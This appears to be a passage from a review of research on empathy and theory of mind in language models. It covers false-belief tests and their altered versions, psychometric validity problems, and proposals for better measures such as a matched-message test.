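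People also don't have to converge on one pattern to use the idiom well. In the practice study, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, played the supporter in the same conversations as the human participants. The study scored each message's novelty as its distance in meaning from the most similar message by another supporter. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, while the top-scoring tenth of human conversations averaged 0.35 to 0.38 and randomly chosen human conversations averaged 0.44. Good human supporters were therefore somewhat more alike than other people, but still much more varied than the models.

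### What comparisons of AI and human empathy show

The preference for AI replies is well established. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) found that outside readers rated AI responses above even those of trained professionals. They rated the professionals' responses no higher for compassion than carefully selected responses by ordinary people.

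How empathetic an AI-written text seems depends on which kind of empathy readers are rating. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by GPT-4. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, the AI texts scored higher for seeming to detect the friend's emotional state (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and for seeming motivated to engage (4.23 against 3.92). They had no significant advantage, and averaged slightly lower, for seeming to come from someone who had felt or lived through something similar.

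The researchers had chosen the AI texts that earlier readers found most human, so these weren't typical. Readers who knew or believed that an AI was the author still gave them 3.23 out of 5 for seeming to share the friend's emotions or experiences. They were presumably rating how the text sounded rather than what they thought its author had been through.

Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, argues that people prefer AI replies for a mundane reason, similar to the wisdom of crowds. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton found that hundreds of widely varying guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair averaged very close to the true weight. A language model has learned from the comforting words of a great many people, and Thornton explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that combining them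 smooths out the flaws of individual responses. On this account, an experiment that compares a model with one person at a time is comparing a crowd with an individual, so the model's advantage is not very surprising.

This fits the finding that model replies are well liked and similar to one another. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because developers also train models towards replies people prefer, which could make the replies better than the average of the text the models learned from. The analogy also has a limit that matters for theory of mind. Averaging works for the animal because it has one true weight, but the two women who sent the same message about the drill felt different things. The reply that best suits the average sender will therefore suit one of them but not the other. Outside readers who know only the message would probably imagine the more typical woman and rate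 the reply by how well it suits her.

Thornton's other analogy is with placebos, treatments with no active ingredient that can still make patients feel better. He uses it to discuss whether people should turn to AI for empathy, and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify doing so. The analogy doesn't explain why raters prefer AI replies, since in many of these experiments they don't know which replies came from AI.

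Beliefs about the author can still change a rating. Several studies have found that people perceive less empathy in a response when they think an AI wrote it. Festor and colleagues found little sign of this, with ratings at most about 0.2 points lower under an AI label than under a human one. Their participants were judging advice to somebody else. In one of the studies they review, people who had shared a personal experience rated a response as less empathic if they believed it came from an AI, and many chose to wait considerably longer for a response from a human. The author's identity may matter more to someone who needs comfort than to an outside reader, although some studies have found the effect in outside readers too.

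### Inferring a writer's ability from their messages

In the practice study, people's scores on two empathy questionnaires didn't predict how empathic their messages were. This is evidence against the idea that expressed empathy reflects an underlying trait, and so against using people's messages to find out how empathic they are. The 968 participants each had three four-minute text conversations with a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. A model scored their messages on the six Lend an Ear components, and the researchers subtracted the scores for the three faults from those for the three merits to get a total between −12 and 12.

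R-squared was between 0.000 and 0.004, so the questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in these totals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Random error in the scores can't account for such a weak relationship. Even if half of the variation in scores were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.09.

People were no better at judging their own performance. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", compared with 9% in the model's ratings. Those who rated themselves highly did not score noticeably higher than the rest.

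So how warm or clumsy a message is provides poor evidence of whether its writer has empathy. The result doesn't extend as easily to theory of mind, because both questionnaires were self-reports of empathy and neither tested whether people could work out what someone else was thinking. Participants also knew they were comforting an AI, and some may have felt for the character without making much effort to show it.

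The coaching part of the experiment is more informative about ability. Between conversations, an AI coach gave some participants feedback and explained the techniques that raise the scores. Their totals rose by about one standard deviation in a session of around 20 minutes. Their ability to infer mental states can hardly have improved that much so quickly, so the score must depend heavily on knowing which techniques to use. Two writers who understand people equally well could therefore score very differently if only one has been taught active listening.

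All the scores came from GPT-4o, which also played the people in trouble and did the coaching. To check the scores, the researchers asked 150 people which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, the raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 73% for a difference of five points and 93% for ten. This supports using the scores to compare clearly better and worse conversations, but not to rank people who are a point or two apart. The raters were also outside readers, and every recipient was a language model, so there are no reports from recipients on whether the messages helped.

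### Choosing raters

The right raters depend on what the researcher wants to know:

| Raters | Best for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients | Whether the person felt understood, and whether an inference about them was right | May be polite, and asking can burden people in distress |
| Outside readers | How a reply comes across to ordinary people | Generous, and know only what the message tells them |
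| Experts | Whether a reply follows good practice, and setting the standard for other raters | Expensive, and may disagree with recipients and each other |
| Language models | Scoring thousands of replies on components where experts agree | Can miss rare but serious faults, such as dismissing someone's feelings |

Only recipients can settle whether a reply was accurate, so researchers studying theory of mind should use them as raters wherever it is safe. If recipients first report their thoughts, as in studies of empathic accuracy, and later rate how understood they felt, researchers can also identify replies that comforted recipients but misread their thoughts.

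The procedure for labelling sentences also works for rating a large collection of messages, with experts as the human coders. If the experts can't agree on a component, the researcher should clarify the question or drop it before using a model, because a model's agreement with unreliable ratings means little. Where the experts do agree, the model's ratings need to match theirs on each component separately. The model should preferably not be the one that wrote the replies or coached their writers.

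All raters should see the message and the reply, without knowing who or what wrote the reply. To judge a writer rather than a single reply, they should also read several of that writer's replies to different people, so they can spot stock phrases.

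## Testing whether a language model infers mental states

A language model that replies well to people might work out what each person believes and wants, or it might have learned which words usually follow messages like theirs. Even many good replies don't show which it is doing. To find out, researchers have given models psychologists' tests, altered those tests, and set models tasks in which they have to act on what someone else believes.

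### Passing the stories and failing small changes

The dispute began with false-belief stories. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Michal Kosinski gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, along with matched stories in which the character was not mistaken. The oldest models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved about 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly the level of six-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

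In one common type of story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the character, Sam, reads the label but can also see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 95% probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of".

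Each answer has more than one explanation:

| Version | "Chocolate" | "Popcorn" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque bag | The model inferred Sam's false belief, or it repeated the usual answer to a familiar story | The model reported what is in the bag and ignored what Sam knows |
| Transparent bag | The model missed that Sam can see inside, or it repeated the usual answer | The model inferred what Sam can see, or it reported what is in the bag |

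Using both versions is much more informative than using either alone, because a model that always repeats the usual answer fails the transparent version, and one that always reports the contents fails the opaque version.

GPT-3.5's completions were also inconsistent. When Ullman had it complete "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", it favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58% to 36%, even though in its other completion the woman believed she had found chocolate.

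Models may fail the transparent-bag story because they misunderstand transparent containers rather than mental states. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what it holds. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such steps removes many of the errors. The errors are still partly failures of theory of mind, which includes inferring what someone knows from what they can see. A prompt that tells the model what Sam can see therefore supplies part of the inference being tested.

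### Whether reasoning models do better

Newer models can reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several of them on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the originals could have been in their training data. Answers earned full, half or no credit. The table reports two stories separately because the models did so badly on them. In both, the moved object is in plain view.

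| Model | Five other altered stories | Two plain-view stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, thinking on | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, thinking off | 70% | 0% |

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label on it, then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it replied that Jake had packed the box himself and corrected its answer, which earned half credit. A model that reasons first can correct such a mistake before answering. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they were already capable of, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

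In one of the plain-view stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes home, not knowing what happened while he was out. The researchers say he will look on the suitcase because he can see the flower there. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered "chest".

De Haan and colleagues reply that this alteration isn't trivial, because noticing it requires picturing the room. The scoring is also debatable. As Adu walks in, he may still think the flower is on the chest and glance there first, and the story's emphasis on his not knowing what happened encourages this reading. The researchers didn't give the stories to people, so it is unclear how many would have answered "suitcase".

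The results they took from an earlier study are more worrying. It used reworded Sally-Anne stories, some with a mistaken character and some without. As OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% when the character was mistaken but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% when the character was right, so its average stayed at 64%. A model that increasingly assumed every character was mistaken would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's o1 improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%, but still got most of them wrong. These models are old, but a high score on false beliefs still means little without a similar score on true ones.

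### Strange Stories, with people for comparison

Some altered items are hard for people too, so a model's failure on them may not show that it lacks theory of mind. To check this, researchers need to give people the same items, as Babarczy and colleagues did with the Strange Stories. They tested five models and 30 university students fluent in English. The set included stories about animals and physical causes as well as stories about people's minds.

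In one story, a captured soldier knows his captors expect him to lie about where his army's tanks are. He tells them the truth, that the tanks are in the mountains. An answer gets full marks if it explains that he expects them to disbelieve him and search elsewhere.

GPT-4o did about as well as the students overall, while GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 did significantly worse. The researchers also wrote a version of each story with fewer clues and another with distracting details. Removing clues lowered the scores of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 significantly more than it lowered people's scores. Adding distracting details significantly lowered the students' scores but not GPT-4o's.

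The difference between GPT-4o's decline and the students' was not significant, so the results don't show that GPT-4o is harder to distract than a person. The results also combine all the kinds of story, so the students may have lost points on questions that weren't about mental states.

Some of the supposedly irrelevant details also matter to the answer. In the distracting version, the soldier has a serious concussion, so a student could reasonably answer that he told the truth because he was confused. The tanks can also move quickly, which gives him another reason not to mind revealing their location. The rubric gives no credit for either answer.

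The study therefore supports a modest version of the defence. A lower score on an altered story doesn't by itself show that a person or a model lacks theory of mind, because the alteration may have made the story harder or changed its best answer. The defence is weaker for the transparent bag, because most adults would presumably notice that it changes the answer.

### What broader tests add

False belief is only one part of theory of mind. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Chinese and English on 8,513 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max exceeded 80%. Scores on tasks familiar from earlier benchmarks clustered near 100%, so those tasks no longer distinguish between good models.

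Most models scored between 80% and 95% on emotions, desires and non-literal language. On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that models tended to choose a particular wrong answer, perhaps the one that describes the scene from the viewpoint they were given instead of the other person's.

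Tong and colleagues required every model to give only the letter of its answer. This makes it much harder to answer a question about how a room looks from the other side, which most people would have to work through. The overall figures are also biased towards GPT-5.1, because the researchers used it to write many of the questions, then revised or discarded those on which its answer differed from the human annotators'.

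In October 2026, *Jev-ToM* reported scores for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna on questions from several existing tests. Luna scored 79.5% on emotions and 84.9% on social uses of language, but 63.5% on beliefs. Its 62.7% on "mental-state application" is the average of its scores on three sets of questions, which were 92.0%, 65.1% and 31.0%.

On the third set, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored 83.5%, although it did much worse than Luna on the other two. The small model probably tended to give answers that happened to be right on that set. The averages alone, 62.7% for Luna and 58.8% for the small model, would suggest that the two had similar abilities.

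### Right answers and how a model reaches them

Even if a model passed all these tests, researchers might still disagree about whether it has theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that they mean different things by the claim. Some mean that the model's answers match people's. Others mean that it reaches those answers by the same computation as people. Some mean, more specifically, that it uses a theory of how mental states cause actions to infer what someone probably believed or wanted from what they did.

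They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching its own forehead suggests that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test might still be a good one for children. Similarly, a false-belief story could be a fair test of a four-year-old but not of a model that has read thousands of similar stories.

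Hu and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. Researchers who credit models with theory of mind mostly show that the models' answers match people's, while those who deny it mostly use altered test items to argue that the computation differs, so both could be right.

One reply is that matching human computation is too strict a standard. Psychologists don't agree on what that computation is. Besides the theory-like account, Hu and colleagues mention that people may imagine themselves in the other person's position or connect visible cues directly to mental states. By Premack and Woodruff's definition, a system has theory of mind if it attributes mental states and uses them to predict behaviour, however it does so. De Haan and colleagues likewise treat a system that acts as if it has the skill as having it.

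But the method still matters, because it determines which other cases the model will get right. The robot, for example, would fail if the dot were blue. Researchers can study a model's method by examining its internal representations, as they have done for emotions, or by checking whether its answers are consistent with each other.

### A test for a consistent theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They tested whether GPT-4o has some stable model of how mental states produce behaviour, even if it doesn't think like a person.

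In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside but has a belief about what each contains, and he likes one or both of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks the box contains nothing he likes and the basket contains something he does. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so the box is the right prediction for the other 23, or about 85%.

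The second setting has the same structure, except that the character waits instead of walking. At a foreign film festival, one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture of the two. The character has beliefs about the films and likes one or both genres.

| Requirement | Question | GPT-4o's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | Do its predictions take account of beliefs, desires and effort? | Largely. They best matched a set of rules that used all three |
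| Abstractness | Does it treat equivalent cases in the two settings alike? | Correlations of 0.48 for actions, 0.78 for inferred beliefs and 0.18 for inferred desires |
| Consistency | If it infers a mental state from an action, does it predict the same action from that state? | Not reliably |

The low correlations are weaker evidence against GPT-4o than they first appear. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is much more inconvenient than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might make different predictions in the two settings. Seeing Jason open the nearest box also reveals little about which fruit he likes, so GPT-4o may have relied on general assumptions, which could reasonably differ between fruit and films. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules meant to capture human reasoning, but they didn't ask people the same questions, so nobody knows how high people's correlations would be.

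The failure of consistency is harder to excuse, because that test compares GPT-4o's answers only with each other and within one setting. An earlier version of the study, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), reports that its predictions and inferences agreed "more often than not". That is a low bar. The researchers asked about each action equally often. If GPT-4o predicted the box 85% of the time, then even a mental state chosen at random would lead back to the right action half the time:

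0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.50

A consistent theory of mind may also matter less in practice than Muchovej and colleagues suppose. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that people have a causal understanding of mental states and can plan with it, but rely on it less as persuasion becomes more natural. A model without such a theory might therefore handle many ordinary conversations, but would be more likely to fail in unfamiliar ones, where habits are less useful.

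Muchovej and colleagues ran their tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to perform similarly but tested none. Their result may not hold for reasoning models, which can check an inferred belief against the action before they answer.

### From answering questions to acting on the answers

Test questions prompt both models and people to think about someone's mind, but the woman who writes about her father and the drill doesn't prompt her friends to do this.

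*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps. The first is recognizing that another person's mind matters, and whether to consider only what that person thinks or also what they think others think. The second is making the inference. On two difficult benchmarks, GPT-4o could nearly always tell from the questions how many levels of belief were involved, so the benchmarks mostly tested the second step.

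*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply an understanding of beliefs. It reversed the false-belief test by having the model create the false belief. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that her marble is in the basket, a model could bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket, send her out and then move the marble. Harder tasks combined several goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs.

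For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals had already been achieved and asked the model about it. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Achieved the goals by acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
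| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The four stronger models answered questions about equally well, with GPT-5 slightly behind the other three. Yet GPT-5 achieved more than twice as many goals as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether GPT-5 answered correctly barely predicted whether it achieved the goal. It achieved 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong.

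The researchers recruited 40 people to do the same tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen. The participants did significantly worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Planning must account for part of the gap between answering and acting. Acting requires a model to track several goals over many steps, whereas it can answer questions one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have correctly inferred what each character would believe and still lost track of its plan.

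GPT-5 could have succeeded by recording who was in which room when, because the characters go wherever they are told and believe whatever they last saw. Keeping such a record is much of what the Sally-Anne test requires of a child, but it falls far short of the understanding needed to comfort someone. Slater and colleagues deliberately started with a simple world and say that their results don't show whether models and people use similar processes.

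They also describe GPT-5 as less robust than people because its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. The standard deviation was about 5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 1 for people. With 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 depends more on context than people do.

### Playing against an opponent

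In Slater's tasks, the other characters never respond. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used two games in which the opponent adapts. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to what the player seems to expect, and the player does well by anticipating its choices.

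Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 0.533 points per round and people averaged 0.545, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371, but its average rose to 0.556 when it was prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

GPT-4.1 may have improved because it thought about the opponent, since its predictions were better than chance. But the same prompt raised DeepSeek's score from 0.359 to 0.502 although its predictions were no better than chance, and it helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds without the prompt, which made it very easy to exploit, and in about 40% with it. Becoming less predictable probably explains much of the gain, so points alone are poor evidence of theory of mind.

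Sohail and colleagues therefore compared each player's choices with those that different strategies would produce. Both people and GPT-5 most closely matched a strategy of considering how one's choices will influence the employer. But GPT-5 changed its choice in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% in the researchers' simulation of the strategy.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. Judging by the choices GPT-5 and people made, GPT-5 was also better at working out how deeply each opponent reasoned.

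However, people had three seconds per choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had the history in its prompt and could reason before choosing. The opponents were programs following fixed rules, so both GPT-5 and the human players could win by detecting a pattern, without thinking of the opponent as having a mind, although the researchers had told the human players that they were playing against a real person.

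### A simulated person with a hidden wish

SAGE, the test with simulated users that PEER and RLVER used, is closer to an ordinary supportive conversation. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated person a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One person may only want to vent, while another wants help analysing a moral dilemma.

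After each reply, the simulated person reasons about how the reply would make the character feel, updates a numerical emotion score, and writes the next message accordingly. The tested model's result is based on the character's emotion at the end of the conversation in each of 100 scenarios.

On the 2025 leaderboard, the latest GPT-4o scored 79.9, GPT-4.1 68.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.9 and o4-mini 35.9. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.8 in the same researchers' experiments, so a GPT-4o result is hard to interpret without the model version's date.

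To validate the scores, Zhang and colleagues compared them with ratings on Barrett-Lennard's relationship questionnaire and found a correlation of 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of people, using the thoughts it had written for the characters it played. The correlation therefore mainly shows that DeepSeek-V3's judgements agree with each other, not that a real person would have felt better.

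One advantage of a simulated person over a real one is that the researchers know what the character wants, because they decided it in advance. A reply that suits a character who wants to vent should disappoint one who wants analysis, so a single template shouldn't please everyone. The emotion score doesn't isolate the model's ability to infer what the character wants, since a model could also raise the score with warmth or flattery. It would be more direct to ask the tested model after the conversation what the character had wanted from it, and compare its answer with the hidden intention.

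## Checking what a text score shows about a system

How much a score proves depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Asking a model what a simulated person wanted would show whether it inferred the wish correctly, but not whether its replies depended on that inference. The model could name the hidden wish when asked and still have sent everyone the same comforting paragraph.

### Five claims about a reply

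| Claim | Evidence needed | Cheaper explanation to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The text contains mental-state language | A count of mental-state terms, with a person checking a sample | Fillers such as "you know", or words copied from the user's message |
| 2. It expresses an inference | Independent coders agree that it attributes a state the user hadn't mentioned | A stock phrase that suits anyone with bad news |
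| 3. The inference is correct | The person's own report, collected before they read the reply | A guess that fits most people in that situation, or one too vague to be wrong |
| 4. The system relied on the inference in replying | When only the belief changes, the reply changes to suit it | The reply merely echoes a detail of the message |
| 5. The system does this across new situations | The same result in unpublished situations of different kinds, including some where the usual answer is wrong | Familiar examples, or a habit that happens to suit the test |

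The claims mostly build on one another, although a system can rely on a wrong inference. Lin (2025) argues more generally in *From Prompts to Constructs* that psychologists need more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a language model to classify text may only have to show that its labels are accurate and reliable. One who concludes that the model itself has theory of mind must also show that the score measures theory of mind.

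Most scores for written text show at best that the text expresses an inference. ToM-Diary's highest level, for example, can't show that the inference is correct, because nobody asked the people in the diaries what they had thought. When a system's replies follow a template like the one Gueorguieva and colleagues found, it can be doubtful whether they express an inference at all.

A system can also score well because it favours one answer. Lin describes a study by Strachan and colleagues that included stories about a faux pas, in which someone gives offence because they don't know something. Llama 2 did poorly on most of the study's theory-of-mind tests but beat people and GPT-4 on the faux pas test. It rigidly tended to say that characters didn't know things, which was the right answer in the standard stories. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, Llama 2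 didn't adjust its answers, much as other models failed on altered false-belief stories.

A system may also make a correct inference and not act on it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Riemer and colleagues' distinction between "literal" theory of mind, predicting behaviour from stated beliefs, and "functional" theory of mind, adapting to the person one is dealing with. Models that did well on the literal kind didn't always manage the functional kind.

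### Why a measure validated on people may not carry over

Perceptive wording is evidence of ability in people because it is hard to produce without that ability. Someone who writes "you thought he'd remembered" has spent years learning how other people react, and has probably made some effort to picture this phone call. Wording is only a rough guide to ability, though, because twenty minutes of coaching can raise a person's empathy score considerably.

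A language model has learned empathetic wording from text by many people who had made the effort to understand someone else. It may also have learned to infer mental states, because doing so helps to predict what people will write. But its wording is weak evidence of this, because training taught it to produce such wording directly.

Lin points out that researchers validate a particular interpretation of a test's scores, not the test once and for all, and that the scores can mean something different for a different kind of test-taker. On one account Lin discusses, a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has the attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, which scores how people describe feelings. Lin suggests that, for a model, the scale may measure skill with the language of emotion.

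*Position* (2025) separates two problems. First, researchers calibrated the test on a population that doesn't include the model, so the model's score has no established meaning. Second, the trait may take a different form in a model, and then even a recalibrated test would measure the wrong thing.

A measure that works for people can fail badly for AI models, and questionnaires are an example. Many include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I notice when friends are upset" and "I rarely notice when friends are upset". *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. In people, scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should. In models they correlated positively (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite. Such response habits explained 81% to 90% of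 the variation in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

A standard check, Cronbach's alpha, would have missed this. Alpha measures how well the items of a questionnaire go together, and it was between 0.85 and 0.96 for models when all the statements pointed the same way, since a model that agrees with everything answers very consistently. On questionnaires with a balance of opposite statements, alpha fell towards zero or below.

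Models may also answer differently when they seem to be being tested. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, when they were asked more questions.

These results show that agreement between items can be high for a model even when the measure has failed, although such agreement is reassuring when the test-takers are people. They don't show that empathy ratings mostly reflect response habits, because a reply to a distressed user is not a self-report.

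Researchers also dispute what theory-of-mind tasks measure in people. A model's success doesn't settle that dispute, because the model may have passed in a way that people don't, just as a robot might pass the mirror test in Hu and colleagues' hypothetical example.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends keeping the theoretical role of the attribute but not the wording of the human test. Researchers should write new items instead of reusing published ones, drop content that assumes human experience, and check that differently worded versions give similar results.

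### Psychiatrists' ratings of a model's profiles

In *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models*, Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge a model's interpretations of people. They used the framework of mentalization-based treatment, a psychotherapy that helps patients understand their own and others' minds. GPT-4.1 played a therapist and asked 15 volunteers, in Italian, about short stories it had written earlier. The volunteers took part in 50 dialogues, about three each. After each dialogue, the model wrote a profile that interpreted the person's answers along six dimensions.

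Five psychiatrists certified in the treatment, with more than ten years' experience, read every dialogue and profile. They rated from 1 to 5 how closely the profile agreed with their own clinical reading of the dialogue and, separately, how coherent its arguments were. The table gives the agreement ratings. Reliability is an intraclass correlation for the average of the five ratings.

| Dimension | Average rating | Reliability |
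| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought and feeling | 3.83 | 0.65 |
| Inner states and outward circumstances | 3.63 | 0.84 |
| Self and others | 3.92 | 0.60 |
| Implicit and explicit | 3.98 | 0.69 |
| Regulation of feelings | 3.88 | 0.78 |
| Overall synthesis | 3.98 | 0.64 |

Averaging five ratings removes much of the disagreement between individuals. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating follows from the figure for all five:

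reliability of one = reliability of five / (5 − 4 × reliability of five)

This gives about 0.23 for the lowest figure in the table and about 0.51 for the highest, so one psychiatrist's rating would be a poor guide to another's. The preprint *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought* (Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues, 2025) presented the same range, 0.60 to 0.84, as the reliability of a single rater, apparently by mistake.

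The published version also adds a useful control. The researchers paired some dialogues with profiles from other dialogues, and the psychiatrists gave these mismatched pairs only 1s and 2s, so they were not just rewarding fluent clinical prose. But the dialogues covered 20 stories, so a swapped profile might have been easy to spot because it discussed the wrong story. A harder control would swap profiles between two people who had discussed the same story, and such pairs must exist among 50 dialogues.

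Of the five claims, the study clearly supports the first two. The profiles contain mental-state language, such as "he may think that…", and they express what experts recognize as inferences. The study also gives some support to the claim that the inferences are correct, because they roughly matched the psychiatrists' own. But the psychiatrists had only the same text as the model, and no participant said whether a profile was right. Three of the five psychiatrists co-wrote the paper, and the study had no profiles by clinicians for comparison.

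The study doesn't test whether the model relied on its inferences, since the model wrote each profile after the dialogue had ended. It also doesn't test new kinds of situation. Epifani and colleagues conclude that the model reproduces the linguistic form of mentalization, which they call "algorithmic reflectivity", without evidence of the experience behind it. That is fair, but the ratings don't show that the model reproduces only the form. The psychiatrists' remarks about emotional flatness were informal, and clinicians' own profiles might be just as flat.

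### The matched-message test

A more direct test uses pairs of messages that differ in what the writer believes but not in the emotion they name. For example:

- "Dad rang on my birthday and I ran for the phone. He wanted to know if I still had his drill. I'm really upset."
- "Dad rang on my birthday and I nearly let it ring out. He wanted to know if I still had his drill. I'm really upset."

The first woman probably thought he had remembered, and the second probably expected nothing good from the call. "I'm so sorry, that must have been really hurtful" answers both messages equally well. "You must have been so hopeful when you saw his name" suits only the first. The procedure is as follows:

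1. Write about 100 such pairs on different events. Have several people say what each writer believed, and keep only the pairs on which they agree.
2. Give the system each message in a separate conversation and collect its replies.
3. Have coders label the replies with the usual measure, such as whether they take the person's perspective.
4. Show other readers both messages and one reply, and ask which message it answers. First remove any phrase the reply has copied from its message, such as "ran for the phone".
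5. Do the same with replies by people who know what each writer believed. If readers can't match these either, the pairs are too similar.

Suppose the results are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Result | Share of replies |
| --- | --- |
| System's replies that coders labelled as taking the person's perspective | 92% |
| System's replies that readers matched to the right message | 60% |
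| Matches expected from guessing | 50% |
| People's replies that readers matched to the right message | 85% |

If readers always recognize a reply that is specific to one message and guess at the rest, then:

share matched = specific share + (1 − specific share) / 2

A result of 60% means only 20% of the system's replies were specific. At least 72 of the 92 percentage points in the perspective-taking score therefore came from wording that would have suited either woman.

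By the same formula, however, readers recognized only 70% of the human replies as specific. If all the human replies were specific, readers miss about three in ten, and the system's true share is nearer 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%. With 200 replies, the margin of error on the 60% is about ±7 points, so the uncorrected share could be from 6% to 34%. On any of these figures, most of the score comes from generic wording.

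Two word-count baselines help interpret the results. One is a program that matches each reply to the message it shares more words with. If it also reached 60%, readers might have been noticing copied words left in the replies. The other predicts the coders' labels from the reply's vocabulary alone, which can work well. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), a statistical model predicted readers' empathy ratings with an average error of 0.44 on a five-point scale, and the features that raised its predictions most were mostly emojis and apologies.

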